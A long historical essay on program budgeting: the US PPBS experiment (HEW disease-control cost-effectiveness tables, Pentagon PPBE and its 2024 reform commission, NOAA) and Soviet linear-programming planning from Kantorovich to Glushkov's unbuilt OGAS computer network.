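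Each heading also needed a measure of output, and the most readily available measures often tracked effort rather than results. For urban commuting, the Budget Bureau's examples included passenger-miles carried and miles of road or track under construction. Both figures would rise if people had to live farther from their jobs. The bureau also suggested comparing average travel time, which is closer to what commuters care about, but it proposed stating even that per mile of road or track.

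Congress continued to grant money by agency and type of expense instead of adopting the new headings. Each agency therefore needed a "crosswalk", a table that translated its program budget into the accounts Congress used, and officials now had to prepare two budgets.

### The disease-control studies

The best-known special studies came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. William Gorham, who had worked at RAND and the Pentagon, ran its new planning office. In 1966 his staff compared programs to combat cancer, tuberculosis, syphilis, arthritis and traffic injuries, and estimated what each would accomplish between 1968 and 1972. Robert Grosse, who worked on the studies, later published the results.

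Screening for cervical cancer shows how the planners calculated the cost of averting a death. They expected to spend $97.8 million in grants on 9.4 million examinations, or $10.44 each. About one examination in 88 would find a cancer, so each case found would cost $913. Early detection would avert a death in 41 percent of cases, which brought the cost to $2,217 per death averted. For cancer of the colon and rectum, the same calculation gave $46,181, about 21 times as much. The examination cost only twice as much. Most of the gap arose because doctors would have to examine nearly 500 people to find one case, and because early detection would avert a death in only 22 percent of cases.

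The comparison across diseases used somewhat different estimates, and its costs for the cancer programs included treating the patients they found. The table below shows selected results, with the cost per death averted rounded.

| Program, 1968–72 | Cost ($ millions) | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted | Benefits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt use | 2.0 | 22,930 | $90 | $1,351 |
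| Motorcycle helmets | 7.4 | 2,398 | $3,100 | $56 |
| Cervical cancer | 118.7 | 34,200 | $3,500 | $9.00 |
| Drunk driving | 28.5 | 5,340 | $5,300 | $21.50 |
| Driver licensing | 6.1 | 442 | $13,800 | $3.80 |
| Tuberculosis | 130.0 | 5,700 | $22,800 | $4.40 |
| Head and neck cancer | 7.8 | 268 | $29,100 | $1.10 |
| Colorectal cancer | 7.3 | 170 | $42,900 | $0.50 |
| Arthritis | 35.0 | none counted | none | $42.50 |

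The last column uses a different criterion, the ratio of a program's benefits to its cost. The benefits are the wages patients would otherwise have lost plus the medical bills they would have avoided. Wages make up most of the total. In Weidenbaum's version of the table, the cervical cancer program has $1,071 million in benefits, of which $998 million is earnings and $73 million is avoided treatment.

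The ranking of the programs depends on the criterion. The cervical cancer program does better than the campaign against drunk driving by cost per death averted, but the drunk driving campaign does much better by earnings, because each death it averted was worth about $115,000 in benefits, compared with $31,000 for cervical cancer. Tuberculosis and driver licensing also change places. The arthritis program moves the furthest. Arthritis seldom kills anyone, so a planner who counts deaths would give the program nothing, but the disease keeps many people from working, so the program ranks above every cancer program by earnings.

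Earnings are a troubling proxy for the value of a life. Men in the 1960s earned more than women, and many women did unpaid work at home, so a program for a women's disease started at a disadvantage. Klarman's *The Road to Cost Effectiveness Analysis* describes how economists tried to correct this by adding an estimated value for housework. Economists also tried subtracting a person's consumption from earnings to find the net gain to everybody else. By this measure, health care for old people always cost more than it was worth. Most officials would not act on such a result, so some economists stopped subtracting consumption, on the ground that the aged were full members of society. That is a decent reason, but it means they changed the formula because of a moral judgment about its result.

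Counting years of life avoids valuing people by their wages. Vaupel (1976) argued that policy analysts should count years of life lost instead of deaths. Almost two-thirds of Americans who died in 1974 were 65 or older, so counting deaths directs attention to the old, while counting lost years gives more weight to people who die young. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman saved from cervical cancer lives another 25 years on average, and a person saved from a drunk driver another 45. The cancer program then costs about $139 per year of life and the drunk-driving program about $119, so the drunk-driving program ranks higher here too. If the crash victims would have lived another 35 years instead, the cancer program would again rank higher.

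The seat belt program ranked first on both deaths and earnings, closely followed by another traffic program, for restraint devices. But the seat belt figures were among the least reliable. The government would spend $2 million on publicity, and the result depended almost entirely on how many people it persuaded to buckle up. Leon Robertson and colleagues later tested seat belt advertisements using a cable television system that could send different advertisements to different households. They observed drivers for months and reported in 1974 that households that received the seat belt messages wore belts no more often than the others. One failed campaign does not prove that every campaign would fail, but it suggests that the planners' top-ranked program depended on their weakest number. Their table did not show how uncertain that number was.

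Still, the studies were an improvement. Without them, an official deciding on a cancer program would mostly have compared its budget with last year's. The studies found that colorectal screening cost far more per death averted than cervical screening, a result that held under both of the department's criteria and did not depend on a delicate assumption. They worked much better for separating good cancer programs from bad ones than for ranking cancer against arthritis.

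### The spread and the end of the requirement

Other governments copied PPBS before anyone knew whether it worked. New York State had begun a version by 1965, and a project at George Washington University helped five states, five counties and five cities set up program budgets. Canada's Treasury Board introduced planning, programming and budgeting across the federal government in the late 1960s. France launched its *rationalisation des choix budgétaires*, or rationalization of budget choices, in 1968 and gradually abandoned it by the mid-1980s. Britain chose a lighter method, Programme Analysis and Review, under which ministers examined a few programs each year from 1971. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished it in 1979.

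The federal requirement ended in June 1971, when the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to the Bureau of the Budget, told agencies that they no longer had to submit program memoranda, multiyear plans or special studies with their budgets. *Reform of Program Budgeting in the Department of Defense* (McCaffery and Jones, 2005) puts the decisive moment in 1969, when it says President Richard Nixon suspended the government-wide experiment, more for political reasons than because of its inefficiency. But it adds that many officials in the executive branch and Congress thought the experiment produced too much paper and took too much staff time.

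### How much agencies used it

Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse published the most detailed contemporary evidence in 1969, a comparison of 16 domestic agencies. They asked how each agency had set up PPBS and whether its leaders used the results. In most agencies, officials planned, programmed and budgeted much as they had before, and PPBS had little influence on major funding decisions. The agencies that used PPBS more tended to have a head who asked for analysis.

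This early verdict came three years after the agencies first used the system and relied largely on officials' accounts of their own work. The study could not measure whether decisions had improved. But officials had reason to tell interviewers that the president's system was working, so their admission that little had changed is fairly convincing.

In 1968 GAO, Congress's auditor, asked 23 agencies whether they discounted future costs and benefits, which means giving less weight to a dollar the later it comes. Fewer than half did, and they used rates from about 3 to 12 percent. At 3 percent, $100 received in 20 years is worth $55 today, and at 12 percent it is worth $10. Two agencies could therefore estimate the same benefits and reach opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead. PPBS was supposed to let the president compare programs across the government, but agencies had not agreed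 on how to value future costs and benefits.

### Rival explanations

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist and the best-known critic of PPBS, thought that no amount of staff or time could have saved it. *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (Jones and McCaffery, 1994) traces this view to an article he wrote in 1961, four years before Johnson's order. The political scientist V. O. Key had asked in 1940 on what basis a government should give a sum of money to one activity instead of another. Wildavsky replied that no general answer was possible. It would require knowing what every program achieves, how the programs affect one another, and how much of one benefit is worth giving up for another. In ordinary budgeting, officials avoid this problem by starting from last year's figures and arguing about small changes.

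Wildavsky also thought that reformers misunderstood what a budget is. He saw the crucial issue as "whose preferences are to prevail" when people disagree over who gets what. A new procedure for comparing programs changes who wins, even if its designers call it a technical improvement. The school lunch's chances of funding, for example, depend on which heading an official puts it under. Wildavsky even saw some use in the slack that reformers wanted to remove, because it left room for ingenuity.

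His first objection is strong when applied to comparing cancer screening with irrigation or the Voice of America, but much weaker for two kinds of cancer screening, where the planners could state costs and effects in the same units. Wildavsky largely accepted this distinction. In a 1969 article on rescuing policy analysis from PPBS, he argued that the demand for a complete program structure was wasting the time of people who could have done useful studies of particular problems.

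Allen Schick, in his standard 1973 account of the system's end, gave the more mundane explanation that PPBS had never become part of how agencies prepared and defended their budgets. Planning offices wrote the memoranda, while separate budget offices prepared the requests in the old accounts. Budget examiners and congressional committees worked from the requests, so officials could ignore the memoranda with little consequence. In Schick's account, agencies could drop PPBS easily because their budgets had never depended on it.

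Defenders of PPBS replied that it had barely been tried. Civilian departments had about nine months between Johnson's announcement and their first plans, while the Pentagon had prepared for a decade. Most of these departments also had few people trained for the work. McCaffery and Jones add that Congress largely ignored the program budgets it received. Members may have found them too bulky to use, and McCaffery and Jones think it just as likely that members feared a budget built by formula would leave them less room to bargain.

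Congress similarly resisted a Pentagon reform that threatened congressional control. In 1966 Robert Anthony, who had followed Hitch as comptroller, proposed to reorganize defense accounts around missions and to record costs when the department used resources instead of when it paid for them. Key members of the appropriations committees rejected the plan, and the opposition was so strong that some people suggested asking Anthony to resign. He returned to Harvard, and the experiment ended.

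Schick and the defenders disagree less than they seem to. If Congress grants money by account, a sensible budget officer will work by account, and the program memorandum becomes an extra document. Wildavsky went further and expected program budgeting to fail even with patient leaders, trained staff and a willing legislature. No agency has had all three, but the Pentagon and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather, oceans and fisheries, have each had some of them for much longer than the civilian departments of the 1960s did.

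### Why the Pentagon kept it

According to McCaffery and Jones, one reason the system survived in defense is that the Pentagon has to plan far ahead anyway, because it buys ships and aircraft that take years to build and then serve for decades. A five-year plan is much more useful to a navy than to an office that mails benefit checks under a formula set by law.

Power also mattered, because President Kennedy distrusted the services' budgeting and told McNamara to take control of it, and PPBS gave McNamara a way to do that. The services disliked the system at first, but they had to learn it to compete for money, and within a few years they were fully engaged. Civilian agencies faced no such pressure because they could usually win their budgets the old way.

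The system that survived was also less ambitious than McNamara's. Melvin Laird, who became defense secretary in 1969, returned many decisions to the services and gave each a fixed budget ceiling to plan within. He said he had "no business being involved" in how many guns went on a destroyer. An admiral who gives up a ship wants the money to go to another Navy program rather than to Air Force missiles, so ceilings made the process easier for the services to accept. But they also weakened the comparison between services that had been McNamara's reason for having PPBS.

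By the early 1980s General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the defense budget still mostly added together what each service wanted. He reported that weapons met their performance goals 70 percent of the time, but their schedules only 15 percent and their cost goals 10 percent. According to Jones and McCaffery, Wildavsky described the Pentagon's system as in place but not really followed. This is probably too harsh, since the multiyear plan does shape what the services request. But the Pentagon's experience is weak evidence against Wildavsky, because the department kept the calendar and the documents while giving up much of the central optimizing he had called impossible.

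A 2003 reform combined the programming and budgeting reviews, moved the department toward a two-year cycle and added "execution" to the name, making it PPBE. The next major review came from the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to examine whether the process still worked. Its 14 members worked for two years and, with their staff, held more than 400 interviews. They credited PPBE with providing a repeatable process that brings analysis to budget decisions, includes the views of many parties and makes leaders consider costs beyond the next year.

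One of the most consistent concerns the commission heard was that the process responded too slowly. A current defense leader said that the time needed to approve and distribute money gives adversaries an advantage in innovation. The commission also found that the guidance meant to direct the budget often came late, reflected consensus more than choice, and sometimes gave no clear direction. Analysts in the secretary's office and the Joint Staff lacked the time and tools for the questions they faced. The budget that went to Congress was still hard to connect with strategy, partly because it listed money by appropriation and military organization instead of by capability, even though sorting spending by purpose had been the central idea of PPBS in 1961.

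The commission proposed replacing PPBE with a Defense Resourcing System divided into strategy, resource allocation and execution. Its principles borrow openly from Enthoven and Smith, including their call to judge budgets by "explicit criteria of national interest". So the commissioners kept the original theory and blamed the procedures that had developed around it.

The changes since then mostly concern how the department may spend money it already has. In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress ordered a cross-functional team to oversee the commission's recommendations. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President’s Budget Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming* (2025) lists what the Pentagon then requested. It wanted two years instead of one to spend 5 percent of its operating funds, because a September expiration date encourages officials to buy low-priority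 things shortly before the deadline. It also asked to move larger sums between programs without approval, raising the limit from $15 million to $40 million for procurement and to $100 million within its science and technology accounts.

These were requests, and Congress would have to approve them even though they would loosen its control. In June 2026 the Pentagon's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page still described modernizing the process as work to be done. Granting the requests would let the department correct a plan faster when a threat or a price changes, but would do little to help it decide what the plan should achieve.

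### NOAA tries again

NOAA brought program budgeting back to a civilian agency in 2002, and it was a promising place for a second trial. The government had assembled NOAA in 1970 from existing organizations whose work overlapped, so the agency stood to gain from planning across them. Its head, Conrad Lautenbacher, was a retired vice admiral who knew the Pentagon's system well. NOAA also put managers in charge of programs that cut across its permanent offices, which gave each purpose an advocate without a reorganization.

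*NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting* (West, Lindquist and Mosher-Howe, 2009) examined the results after several years. The agency had defined its goals more clearly, and its divisions communicated better. But the system took a lot of time and effort, and some employees thought it harmed NOAA's scientific mission. It had also done little to shift money or responsibilities between parts of the agency.

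NOAA had more time, a head who wanted the system and only one agency's work to compare, but its money stayed mostly where it was. This makes haste a less convincing explanation for the failures of the 1960s. The NOAA case fits the defenders' other arguments better. West and colleagues report that NOAA introduced complex routines without adequate resources, and Congress had not changed how it appropriated money. They also see support for Wildavsky, because NOAA ran into the limits of what anyone can analyze and its offices were loyal to their own work.

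NOAA's clearer goals are still worth something, because an agency can learn from stating its objectives even if it cannot use them to compute a better budget. But PPBS was supposed to produce a better budget, and busy people were asked to fill in forms for that reason.

### What outlived the budget system

Most agencies stopped writing program memoranda, but many kept the analysts they had hired to write them. The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman argues in *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022) that this was the lasting effect of PPBS. The system created planning and evaluation offices across the government, and their staff brought what she calls the economic style of reasoning. They treated a policy as a choice among alternatives, asked what each would cost and achieve, and preferred the most efficient.

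New institutions then reproduced this style. Universities opened schools of public policy to train the analysts agencies wanted. Gorham left the health department in 1968 to lead the Urban Institute, a research organization that evaluated social programs. Alice Rivlin, who had worked in the same planning office and later run it, became the first director of the Congressional Budget Office in 1975. Congress had found little use for program budgets, but it now had its own staff of economists, and members had to consider their cost estimates when writing laws.

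Popp Berman thinks this had a political downside. The claims that all citizens have a right to health care, or that a factory has no right to poison a river, do not depend on cost-effectiveness. As the economic style became the normal way to discuss policy in Washington, such claims came to sound naive, and efficiency replaced aims like equality. In her account, this constrained Democrats more than Republicans. Democrats staffed and respected the analytic offices, while Republicans under Ronald Reagan used economic analysis when it supported deregulation and more readily ignored it when it did not.

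The argument fits the disease-control studies, where a formula that few voters saw gave a man's life more weight than a woman's. It is harder to show how much PPBS itself was responsible. Popp Berman traces a separate route by which economists changed antitrust law and regulation, and the inflation and slow growth of the 1970s would have made efficiency attractive to any government. The style also did not always work against equality. Economists at the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that ran Johnson's War on Poverty, championed a guaranteed minimum income, and in 1968 the agency began paying for an experiment in New Jersey that gave cash to poor families. The researchers mainly set out to measure how much less the families would work.

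## Computing a national plan: Soviet linear programming and the OGAS network

Some Soviet mathematicians hoped to come close to computing a plan for an entire economy, whereas American budget reformers asked officials to compare programs and never expected a computer to work out the whole federal budget. The Soviet state already owned the factories and set their targets, so in principle planners could put every plant and product into one calculation and solve it for the best plan. The mathematicians had a method that worked for a single factory, but they never got to try it on the whole country.

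### Kantorovich's planning problem

The plywood engineers who consulted Leonid Kantorovich had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. They wanted as much peeled wood as possible in the fixed proportions the plant needed, a mix Kantorovich later called a "given assortment". Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, points out that the problem involved no prices, costs or profits.

As a smaller example, suppose plants A and B each have 100 hours of machine time. In an hour, A can make 4 sheets or 2 towels, and B can make 3 of either. The planners want one sheet for every towel, so the objective function is the number of sheet-and-towel pairs, and the constraints are the hours available at each plant.

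If each plant made its own pairs, A would produce 133.3 and B 150, or 283.3 in all. They can do better by specializing. A gives up 2 sheets for each towel it makes, while B gives up only 1, so B should make only towels, 300 of them. If A then spends x hours on sheets and the rest on towels, the plants make equal numbers of sheets and towels when 4x = 300 + 2(100 − x), so x is 83.3 hours. Together they produce 333.3 pairs, about 18 percent more, with the same machines and hours.

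The solution also gives each plant's hours a shadow price, which is how much one more hour would improve the objective. An extra hour at B produces 3 more towels, so A can move half an hour from towels to sheets, and together the plants make 2 more pairs. An extra hour at A yields only 1.33 more pairs. A ministry that could add one more shift should therefore add it at B.

Now suppose the planners want two sheets for every towel. Plant A should make only sheets, and B should divide its time.

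| | One sheet per towel | Two sheets per towel |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 83.3 hours on sheets, 16.7 on towels | 100 hours on sheets |
| Plant B | 100 hours on towels | 22.2 hours on sheets, 77.8 on towels |
| Output | 333.3 pairs | 233.3 sets |
| Value of an extra hour at A | 1.33 pairs | 1.33 sets |
| Value of an extra hour at B | 2 pairs | 1 set |

The machines and workers are the same in both columns, but an hour at B was worth 50 percent more than an hour at A and is now worth 25 percent less, so the ministry should now put the extra shift at A. Anyone who saw only the shadow prices might think they measure how good each plant is, but they depend just as much on the ratio of sheets to towels that somebody decided the country needs.

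Shadow prices appealed to Kantorovich because they could guide managers who knew nothing about the rest of the economy. In the first plan a towel is worth 2 sheets, because A gives up 2 sheets to make a towel. If the state sets prices in that ratio, B's manager will maximize the value of the plant's output by making only towels, as the plan requires. If the state prices sheets and towels equally, A's manager will make only sheets, and the country will get at most 300 pairs.

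But even with the right prices, planners have to send some plants quantities as well. When a towel is priced at 2 sheets, A earns the same from either product, so prices alone won't lead its manager to spend exactly 83.3 hours on sheets. Gardner's own example, which has two peeling machines, has the same problem.

An early success showed how optimizing one plant alone could cause problems for others. The Egorov railroad car works in Leningrad used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal with less waste and halved its scrap, which steel plants in the region had been counting on. According to Gardner, the city's party headquarters summoned Kantorovich on suspicion of sabotaging the economy, and the military protected him because it needed him for its atomic program. This was the kind of suboptimization that worried Hitch at RAND. Kantorovich proposed including the steel plants in the calculation,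 and eventually the rest of the economy.

### How long the calculation would take

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked whether a computer could finish such a calculation. The best methods with a guaranteed running time needed a number of steps roughly proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error planners will accept. If the constraints grow in step with the quantities, the running time grows as n^3.5. A problem ten times as large then takes about 3,000 times as long, and one a thousand times as large about 30 billion times as long.

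Shalizi took the size of the Soviet planning problem from the economist Alec Nove, who counted 12 million different products in 1983, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. A good solver in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes. But to account for transport, the plan has to treat a winter coat in Smolensk and the same coat in Moscow as different goods. With a thousand locations, which Shalizi thought a very low number, the 12 million variables become 12 billion. Even if the smaller problem took only one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years. The plan would also have to list goods by date if they spoil or if people need them in a particular season.

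Shortcuts do not help much. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. Calculating only the shadow prices and leaving the quantities to managers was, as far as anyone knew, as hard as calculating the whole plan. Splitting the economy into independent parts would save an enormous amount of time, but the parts are not independent, since every industry draws on the same supply of labor. Shalizi noted that if planners split it anyway and let each part ignore the others, the parts would look a lot like firms in a market.

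This objection is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2012. Shalizi's one second was generous, and by his own rule of thumb computers would have needed about a decade to reach it. Extending the same rule to 2026 shrinks his thousand years to roughly a century on a desktop machine. Solvers have also changed. Google's PDLP repeatedly multiplies by the table of constraints instead of solving a large system of equations at every step. Each repetition takes little computation if most entries in the table are zero, and graphics chips can share the work. Shalizi's formula was only an upper limit for the hardest cases, and methods like PDLP can be far faster on some very large problems. But the number of repetitions varies greatly between problems, and a national plan might need many.

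Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union*, had already given Nove a different answer by arguing that planners do not need the best plan. They can start with a list of final goods, work backward to the steel, cloth and electricity required, and check whether the country has enough labor and equipment. If it doesn't, they trim the list and try again. Solving the equations for 10 million products by the standard textbook method would have taken a large computer of the time more than 30,000 years. But most products use only a small fraction of the others as direct inputs. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed an average of 631 direct inputs per product and used an approximate method that improves its answer in rounds, which cut the estimated time to 63 seconds.

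Their method can also account for geography. If we multiply their 10 million products by a thousand locations and keep their other assumptions, the same computer would need about 12 days. But the method solves an easier problem. Working backward from a list of goods requires a fixed recipe for each one, so planners can use the calculation to check whether 333 pairs of sheets and towels are feasible, but not to work out that B should make the towels. Cottrell and Cockshott also described a search method for getting as close as possible to the target list, and they admitted that it might settle on a plan that is better only than similar plans. They thought this was acceptable because no real market reaches the optimum either. That is a reasonable standard for judging an economy, but it gives up the promise of finding the optimum, which had made linear programming so attractive.

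In *Planned Economies* (2021), a set of notes he last updated in April 2025, Shalizi still doubted that Cockshott had appreciated how hard the problem is, and still listed scale as one of two main obstacles to planning a whole economy. Faster chips do little to answer his further objection, that linear programming assumes the ten-thousandth towel takes as much labor and material as the first, when many activities have a large fixed cost. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it carries one passenger, and planners cannot schedule half a flight. Fixed costs like this take the problem outside linear programming, and no known method is fast on every problem that includes them.

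Soviet planners were far from these limits. In the mid-1980s Gosplan, the state planning committee, balanced supply and demand for only about 2,000 goods in its annual plans, according to figures cited by Cottrell and Cockshott. The supply agency and the ministries brought the total to around 200,000, while the economy produced 24 million different items by the same count. A factory could meet its plan for "shoes" without making any in the sizes people needed.

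### What a faster computer leaves unsolved

The other main obstacle Shalizi identifies is deciding what the plan should maximize. A private firm can compare a towel with a sheet by the profit on each, but a national planner sets the prices and so cannot use profit to decide what is worth making. Kantorovich avoided the difficulty by assuming that somebody had already fixed the proportions in which goods would be produced. Shalizi argues that this does not solve the problem, because choosing the proportions expresses the same preferences as choosing how much weight to give each good. No individual could have real preferences about 12 million products in a thousand places, so a planner would have to make most of them up.

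Voting helps only partly, because citizens can vote on summaries but not on 12 billion numbers. If they chose more textiles and fewer tractors, a planning office would still have to decide how many of the textiles should be towels. As the two plants show, even that small decision can determine which town gets the next machine. Shalizi worried that filling in such details looks like technical work but involves values as much as the vote did.

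Cottrell and Cockshott have a partial answer. They would let people vote on how to divide the nation's labor among investment, public services and private consumption, and let shoppers decide the rest. Each consumer good would have a price in hours of labor. If a shirt took 2 hours to make and sold out even at a price of 3, planners would order more shirts, and if it sold only at 1, they would order fewer. Planners would thus get the weights from sales instead of having to write them down in advance. Cottrell and Cockshott would also keep incomes fairly equal, which matters because ordinary markets give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. But missile defense and clean rivers aren't sold in stores, so planners would still need a vote on them and somebody to interpret it.

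A computer also cannot check whether its data are true. Mathematicians have methods that handle random errors well on average, when mistakes fall equally in both directions, but deliberate errors are much worse. Suppose plant B can make 3 items an hour but reports to the ministry that it can make only 2.5. The best plan based on these figures yields 300 pairs, and B can finish its share in 83 hours and rest for the other 17. The country loses 33 pairs, and a computer a million times faster would return the same plan. Soviet managers had strong reasons to understate their capacity in this way.

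### The optimal-planning school

Kantorovich's followers tried to turn his method into a general theory of how a socialist economy should run, which they called the optimal functioning of the socialist economy. The school was based mainly at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow. Aron Katsenelinboigen (1986), who helped develop the theory for its first fifteen years, describes the school in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*.

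In the mid-1960s the school gave up on planning the economy as one giant problem and divided it into levels, as the Soviet state already did. The center would solve a broad problem and work out prices. Each ministry would use those prices to solve its own problem and set more detailed prices for its enterprises. Each factory would then maximize its profit. If the prices were right, the most profitable choice for the factory would also be the best one for the country. Katsenelinboigen considered this link between local and national objectives the group's main theoretical contribution, and it addressed the kind of trouble the railroad car works had caused.

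It also explains why Katsenelinboigen disliked the economic reform of 1965, which gave profit a larger role in judging enterprises. The reform's supporters wanted to keep setting prices according to Marx's labor theory of value, which derives the value of a good from the labor needed to make it. If prices are wrong, an enterprise seeking profit will put more effort into making the wrong things, as plant A would if a towel sold for no more than a sheet.

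The economists disagreed about what the economy as a whole should optimize. Viktor Novozhilov, who had shared the Lenin Prize with Kantorovich in 1965, proposed producing a fixed list of final goods with the least total labor. This goal sounded Marxist and was easy to write down. Katsenelinboigen objected that planners would have to convert every kind of work into a common unit, deciding, for example, how many hours of a porter's time equal an hour of a surgeon's. He also objected that the model took the list of final goods as given, so it did not address what the country should produce.

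Katsenelinboigen and his colleagues wanted the economy to maximize people's satisfaction. Planners would compare the usefulness of final goods, so they could calculate whether to produce more housing or more clothing. This goal is closer to what an economy is for, but it requires measuring satisfaction. Economists published a good deal about "social utility" without producing a figure that Gosplan could use. Cottrell and Cockshott called the search "quixotic" and thought it did harm, because researchers who wanted a perfect plan lost interest in simpler tables that might have made the actual plan more consistent.

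Both sides continued to publish, and ideology made the dispute harder to follow. Kantorovich argued that his shadow prices agreed with the labor theory of value because they were proportional to the labor each good required. Shalizi points out that Kantorovich's proof would work equally well for electricity or water, since it only needs an input that planners have listed first. He suspects that a mathematician of Kantorovich's ability noticed this.

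The school was slower to see that its models assumed an enterprise would give its superiors complete and accurate information and try to exceed its plan. Katsenelinboigen wrote that economists should have derived this behavior from what workers and managers stood to gain, rather than simply assuming it. In the 1970s a group under Alexander Lerner, at an institute for control research, tried to design rewards for truthful reporting. Lerner lost his job after saying he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and the work made little further progress.

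Soviet leaders spent heavily on mathematical economics. Katsenelinboigen estimated that about 100 people earned the higher Soviet doctorate in the field and 1,000 earned the degree below it. He thought leaders liked the new methods because they seemed to offer a more efficient economy without requiring leaders to share power, whereas market reforms would have weakened party control over appointments. Their interest faded when growth kept slowing. Gosplan set up a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s, then demoted it and merged it into another about ten years later. Gosplan's journal printed ten articles on the subject in 1972 and two in 1979, then dropped its heading for the subject.

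Optimal planning was most useful for narrow problems such as transport. Katsenelinboigen believed it could also have improved planners' judgment without any numbers, for example by teaching them how charging rent for natural resources would change other prices. He regretted that the academy for senior managers taught it mainly as a way to solve particular exercises. Statistical forecasting, a less ambitious branch of the field, had more influence on long-range planning. Its main forecast was unwelcome because it implied that Soviet output per person would not overtake American output per person by the 1990s.

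### From Kitov's proposal to OGAS

A national plan needed data from the whole country, and Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet engineer colonel, proposed a way to collect it. He had come across Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a secret military library in 1952, when the Soviet press was still denouncing the subject as a capitalist pseudoscience. According to *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012), in the fall of 1959 he was apparently the first person anywhere to propose a nationwide computer network for civilian use.

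The armed forces needed computer centers for wartime, but these would have little to do in peacetime, so Kitov proposed using them to process economic data until a war began. Gerovitch recounts that the military did not want to mix the two functions. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) reports that the proposal also failed to win the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a much larger version of the idea in the 1960s. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes a network with three levels. Some 20,000 computers at factories and other important sites would connect to hundreds of regional centers, which would send data to a central hub in Moscow. Authorized users could enter and retrieve information anywhere in the system. Glushkov also wanted electronic receipts to replace cash. Building the network would take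 30 years and employ 300,000 people.

Proponents of the network argued that officials could not keep up using paper records. By 1960 about 3 million officials were tracking the flow of goods, and one forecast held that within 20 years, meeting the growth targets would require as many officials as the country had workers. Reynolds gives the network's cost as 20 billion rubles, while P2P Foundation's *OGAS* gives at least 100 billion and adds that Glushkov expected savings of five times the first fifteen years' investment.

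The Soviet Union had far too few computers for Glushkov's network. In January 1970 it had about 5,500 working computers, while the United States had 62,500, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). The network's lowest level alone would have needed almost four times the Soviet total. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to develop the national system, got its first computer in 1967, four years after its founding. The institute had no building of its own, so it kept the machine, which was slow and unreliable, in a local high school. Gerovitch's essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) adds that the institute's first "network" consisted of this machine and one in Leningrad.

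American officials took the plans more seriously than Soviet leaders did. On October 15, 1962, a CIA analyst was briefing Robert Kennedy and other officials on the Soviet cybernetic threat at McNamara's house when news of the missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger warned that if America kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". President Kennedy's science adviser appointed a panel of experts, who were much less worried. The economist Kenneth Arrow compared the Soviet work to the ordinary operations research of American companies and said that nobody had found a good use for all the data the Soviets collected. The CIA had mistaken enthusiastic articles by Soviet scientists for government policy.

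### The October 1970 decision

Glushkov's proposal reached the Politburo on October 1, 1970. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised to support it, but neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal to put computers in important production centers without connecting them.

P2P Foundation reports that the Central Statistical Administration was sponsoring the network and that Garbuzov saw it as a threat to his own Ministry of Finance. An agency that could see every transaction in the economy would know more about money than his ministry did. Glushkov had hoped the 1971 party congress would authorize the network, but it endorsed only the expansion of local systems. He later tried a different network plan, which also got too little money. Reynolds writes that Glushkov came to suspect American spies of interfering.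 Glushkov died in 1982.

Historians broadly agree on these events but explain them differently. Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds stresses the threat to established power. Officials at every level resisted a computer system that would take over decisions they usually made, and they delayed it with repeated reviews and reorganizations until no reform was left for a network to serve. He also sees a contradiction in the scientists' hope of reforming the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined" (quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*).

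Benjamin Peters, whose book is the fullest history of OGAS, puts more weight on rivalry within the state. In Reynolds's summary, Soviet administrators behaved more like competitors in an unregulated market than parts of one hierarchy, and got things done through personal favors and informal ties. Americans built their first network because universities, companies and the military cooperated, often with government money, while Soviet agencies had no comparable way to work together. Danny Reviews quotes Peters as saying that the story has "far less to do with the technology itself" than with institutions.

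The Ministry of Defense's conduct fits Peters's account especially well. In the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the ministry to share the network it was building for itself. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for, while the economists got none: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The officials were protecting their budget, and their reply doesn't sound like fear that a computer would replace them.

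*Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (Safronov 2022) uses archival documents to argue that officials did not oppose computerized planning as such. The hardware and software were weak, and the planners' actual procedures were hard to program. Each participating agency also interpreted the project to suit itself and tried to lead it. Safronov concludes that the main obstacle was a lack of command in the command economy. His account of the politics is close to Peters's, but he gives the technical problems more importance, and the count of 5,500 computers supports that emphasis.

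The later history also supports Peters and Safronov over the simpler explanation that officials feared computers. Ministries and factories readily accepted computers they could control. A declassified CIA report describes the many separate "automated management systems" they acquired, from simple bookkeeping programs to large systems that handled economic data. Gosplan built one as well, but Cottrell and Cockshott cite a study that found the system had to follow Gosplan's existing methods because Gosplan would not pay for anything else.

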